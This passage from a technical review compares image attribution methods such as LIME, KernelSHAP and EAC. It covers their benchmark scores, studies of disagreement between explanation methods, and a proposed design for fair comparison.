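Much of this computation came from the way they sampled. They drew a separate set of 50,000 coalitions for each region and scored each coalition with and without that region. A picture with 20 regions would then need two million runs, although only about one million different masked versions of it exist.

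EAC saves time by training a small surrogate for each image:

f′(b) = last layer of the classifier, applied to h(b)

Here b is the list of switches, and h is a small network that learns to predict the classifier's inner features from b. The last layer keeps the classifier's own weights. Sun and colleagues object that LIME's linear surrogate is too simple, but they describe their own h as a simple linear network. If h is linear, each logit is still a weighted sum of the switches, and only the conversion from logits to probabilities is non-linear, so the surrogate can't represent a logit that rises only when two regions are both visible.

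The table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, in percent. DeepLIFT is a method that passes credit backwards through the network.

| Method | Regions | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | Segment Anything | 83.4 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 16.6 |
| LIME | Superpixels | 76.6 | 25.3 | 79.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | Superpixels | 75.2 | 25.3 | 78.2 | 17.0 |
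| KernelSHAP | Superpixels | 64.5 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 20.1 |

The paper describes DeepLIFT as the second-best method on insertion, but in its table LIME is ahead of DeepLIFT on both collections. DeepLIFT comes second only on deletion, by about 0.3 points or less.

EAC's lead could come from its regions or its scoring, because its rivals differed in both. A further experiment kept the Segment Anything regions and changed only the surrogate:

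| Surrogate | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC's | 81.8 | 12.5 | 87.1 | 13.7 |
| Linear | 78.1 | 14.1 | 74.9 | 14.4 |
| EAC's, without the classifier's own last layer | 50.4 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

On ImageNet, a linear surrogate with Segment Anything regions scored 78.1 for insertion, 1.5 points more than LIME with superpixels. Replacing the linear surrogate with EAC's added another 3.7 points. Taken at face value, the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of regions. On COCO, the linear surrogate with Segment Anything regions scored 4 points below LIME with superpixels.

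However, the two tables are not directly comparable. EAC's deletion score on ImageNet is 23.8 in one and 12.5 in the other, so something else in the set-up must have changed. We can safely conclude that EAC's surrogate beat a linear one on the same regions, but we do not know how much the regions contributed.

LIME and KernelSHAP used the same superpixels, but LIME's insertion score was 12 points higher on ImageNet and 24 points higher on COCO. On a related measure, Pihlgren and Främling found an average difference of at most 0.4 points between the two formulas when everything else was equal. The much larger gap here suggests that sampling or settings also differed. KernelSHAP's insertion scores varied by less than 0.01 points over three runs. This does not show that each individual ranking was stable, because the scores are averages over many images, and errors in individual rankings can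 cancel out.

EAC also did well in a user study. Six graduate students in relevant fields chose the most understandable of eight explanations for each of 200 images, and three students judged each image. At least two agreed on 184 images, choosing EAC for 137 of them, DeepLIFT for 13, KernelSHAP for 8 and LIME for 3. The students saw whole objects next to fragments and scattered pixels, so they were probably responding to the outlines.

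### Later comparisons

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) proposes another way to define the units of an explanation and compares it with KernelSHAP and other methods on five image collections. The results are averages over three networks: ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four collections and the best deletion score on three. The paper attributes KernelSHAP's weak results to its regions, because SLIC superpixels did not follow object outlines and an alternative called Otsu, which splits a picture into two parts, was too coarse.

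This fits the earlier evidence that regions matter, but the winning method again used its own units. KernelSHAP's scores on SLIC superpixels also varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.15 and 0.29, so differences of a few hundredths between methods would be hard to detect in a small sample.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) found smaller differences. It tested KernelSHAP and four other methods, not including LIME, by how often their explanations reproduced the classifier's prediction. With a measure based on superpixels, KernelSHAP scored between 0.957 and 1 on six datasets. It was the best of the five methods on five datasets and the worst on the sixth, where all five scored between 0.957 and 0.97. Similar scores would be expected, because the procedure aimed at 95% confidence for every method. A method that ranks parts of the image poorly might reach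 the same level by keeping more of the image.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanations conflict and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought importance values could not be compared across methods, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

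The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same rank and sign. The other two measures compare whole rankings. One is Spearman's correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order. If one method ranks eyes, nose, mouth and another ranks nose, eyes, mouth, their feature agreement for the top three is 1, but their rank agreement is 1/3, their correlation is 0.5 and they agree on the order of 2/3 of the pairs.

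In the study that Sarpong and Commey cite as evidence of widespread disagreement, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods on a news text classifier, but LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed on images. For a ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs, their rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement 0.95 and their signed rank agreement 0.82. The strong disagreement on images was between gradient-based methods that score individual pixels. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, was 0.001.

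In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7%. They often based their choice on a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had seen such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation fits the model better.

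### When LIME and KernelSHAP must agree

LIME and KernelSHAP had an advantage in the image experiment because both scored the same hand-drawn regions from the PASCAL VOC dataset. These regions outline whole objects from a limited set of categories, so many photographs have only a few. With so few regions, part of their agreement follows from the mathematics.

Both methods weight a masked image only by how many regions it shows. If a program scores all the coalitions and LIME has no ridge penalty, the difference between the values of two regions i and j is

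φᵢ − φⱼ = weighted average of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

over all coalitions S that contain neither region. Each term compares showing i with showing j in the same context. The two methods differ only in how they weight contexts of different sizes.

With two regions, the only context is the blank picture, so LIME and KernelSHAP always rank the regions in the same order. With three, each pair has two contexts, one with the third region hidden and one with it visible. KernelSHAP and large-bandwidth LIME both give each context a weight of 1/2, so they also rank the regions in the same order for any classifier. Their rankings can first differ with four regions, the number in the bicycle example. KernelSHAP then gives contexts with zero, one and two other regions visible total weights of 1/3 each, while large-bandwidth LIME gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

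The high agreement that Krishna and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the methods would agree on photographs with 60 superpixels. More regions allow real differences between the methods and also increase sampling error.

If LIME ranks region i above region j and KernelSHAP does the reverse, even after enough sampling, the bracket in the formula must be positive in some contexts and negative in others. The order of the two regions therefore depends on what else is visible. This happens in the version of the bicycle example where the classifier needs all three parts. The cycle path raises the score more than a bicycle part does when nothing else is visible, but less than the third part does when the other two are visible.

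### Different networks, different maps

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* reports a different kind of disagreement. The researchers used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. For each network, they trained ten small prediction modules from different random starting points. They explained the predictions with LIME, Grad-CAM and a method that covers one square of the picture at a time.

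LIME's maps for a single network were fairly similar across the ten versions, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.88. Maps for different networks agreed little. For the method with squares, the average correlation between networks was near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

The networks may use different evidence, so this doesn't show that the explanation methods failed. The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely from general picture quality. After the researchers removed the effect of quality, the VGG predictions barely correlated with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. A map that is correct for one network could therefore be wrong for another with similar accuracy.

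The study also compares LIME with the slower method of covering squares, using one model, an average of all 60 versions. LIME's surrogate explained 60% to 70% of the variation in this model's scores on masked pictures, but the correlation between LIME's maps and those from covering squares was only about 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers conclude that LIME can't replace the slower method here.

That conclusion treats the squares as the standard, but the two methods altered the picture in very different ways. One covered parts of it with black squares of three sizes, one square at a time. The other split it into at most 150 superpixels and replaced a random 30% of them, on average, with the picture's mean colour. Different maps are therefore unsurprising, and the difference doesn't show which map is closer to what the model uses.

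### An error or a different question?

When two methods conflict, at least one of them may be wrong. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the true explanation is harder to find for more complex models, so each method gives a different false one. Alternatively, the methods may measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) supports this view by showing that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all approximate the model with a simpler function, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. The paper also proves that no method can be best in every neighbourhood.

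Sarpong and Commey propose a way to separate these possibilities. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same score for the same units, then compares their fills and definitions of absence, and then measures each method's sampling error against a much longer run. They count a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

A KernelSHAP run with too few samples gives inaccurate estimates of the Shapley values, and a longer run will reveal the error. A correct Shapley value can still lead to a wrong conclusion if someone uses it to answer a different question, such as whether covering one wheel would change the prediction. The analyst can answer that question by covering the wheel and running the classifier again.

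*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more, and lets the developer choose how much. This could make a model easier to explain. But once a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

### A fair comparison

The faults in these studies suggest how to compare LIME and KernelSHAP fairly. For the 13 facial areas, for example, the researchers would:

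1. Have both methods explain the same score, the similarity of a given pair.
2. Use the same regions for both, then repeat the comparison with a second division of the face.
3. Use the same fill for both explanations, and test them with that fill and at least one other.
4. Allow both methods the same number of runs of the model.
5. Repeat each method with several seeds, to compare the gap between methods with the noise floor.
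6. Both hide and reveal the parts, and compare the results with a random order and an order by area.
7. Build any global ranking on one set of images and test it on another.

A face divided into 13 areas can be masked in only 8,192 ways, so the researchers could also score them all and calculate both rankings without sampling error. If KernelSHAP did worse than LIME after 500 runs but not after all 8,192, sampling error would explain the gap. Any gap that remained after all 8,192 would come from the two methods' different definitions of importance.

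*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses some of these controls to compare versions of LIME with different weights and surrogates. Every version uses the same random stream to generate its 1,000 masked images. The explanations fill masked regions with the mean colour and the deletion test fills them with zeros, so no version benefits from sharing the test's fill. LIME and KernelSHAP can't share masked images so easily, because they mostly sample images with different numbers of visible regions, so the closest equivalent is to give both methods the same number of runs.

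That experiment covers only 50 images. If each method explained a different set of 50 images and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, as some of KernelSHAP's did in *MorphoSHAP*, the difference between the two methods' average scores would have a standard error of 0.04. Testing both methods on the same images and averaging the differences removes the variation from some images being easier than others.

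Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026 includes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It overlaps with this design but has a different purpose:

| Choice | Fair comparison | Ten-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Score and model | Same for both methods | State them |
| Regions | Same for both methods | State them, and how the display changes the values |
| Fill and meaning of absence | Same for both, with a second fill in the test | State them (two items) |
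| Coalitions and number of runs | Same number of runs | State the sampling method and number |
| Seeds | Several | State them, with the variance where feasible |
| Faithfulness | Deletion and insertion, with random and area controls | At least one measure, plus one of stability |
| Images | Separate sets for building and testing global rankings | No such item |
| Randomized model or labels | Not included | At least one such check |
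| Axioms and known failures | Not included | State them (two items) |

The checklist would have shown that information about KernelSHAP's score was missing from the study of faces. But a study can report every item on the checklist and still make an unfair comparison. Sun and colleagues state that EAC used Segment Anything and the other methods used superpixels, but we still can't tell whether the segmentation or another difference between the methods produced the better scores.

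The check with a randomized model would be a useful addition to the fair design. If a method ranks the eyes first both for a trained network and for the same network with random weights, the ranking probably reflects the contrast or size of the eyes in the photographs rather than anything the network learned.
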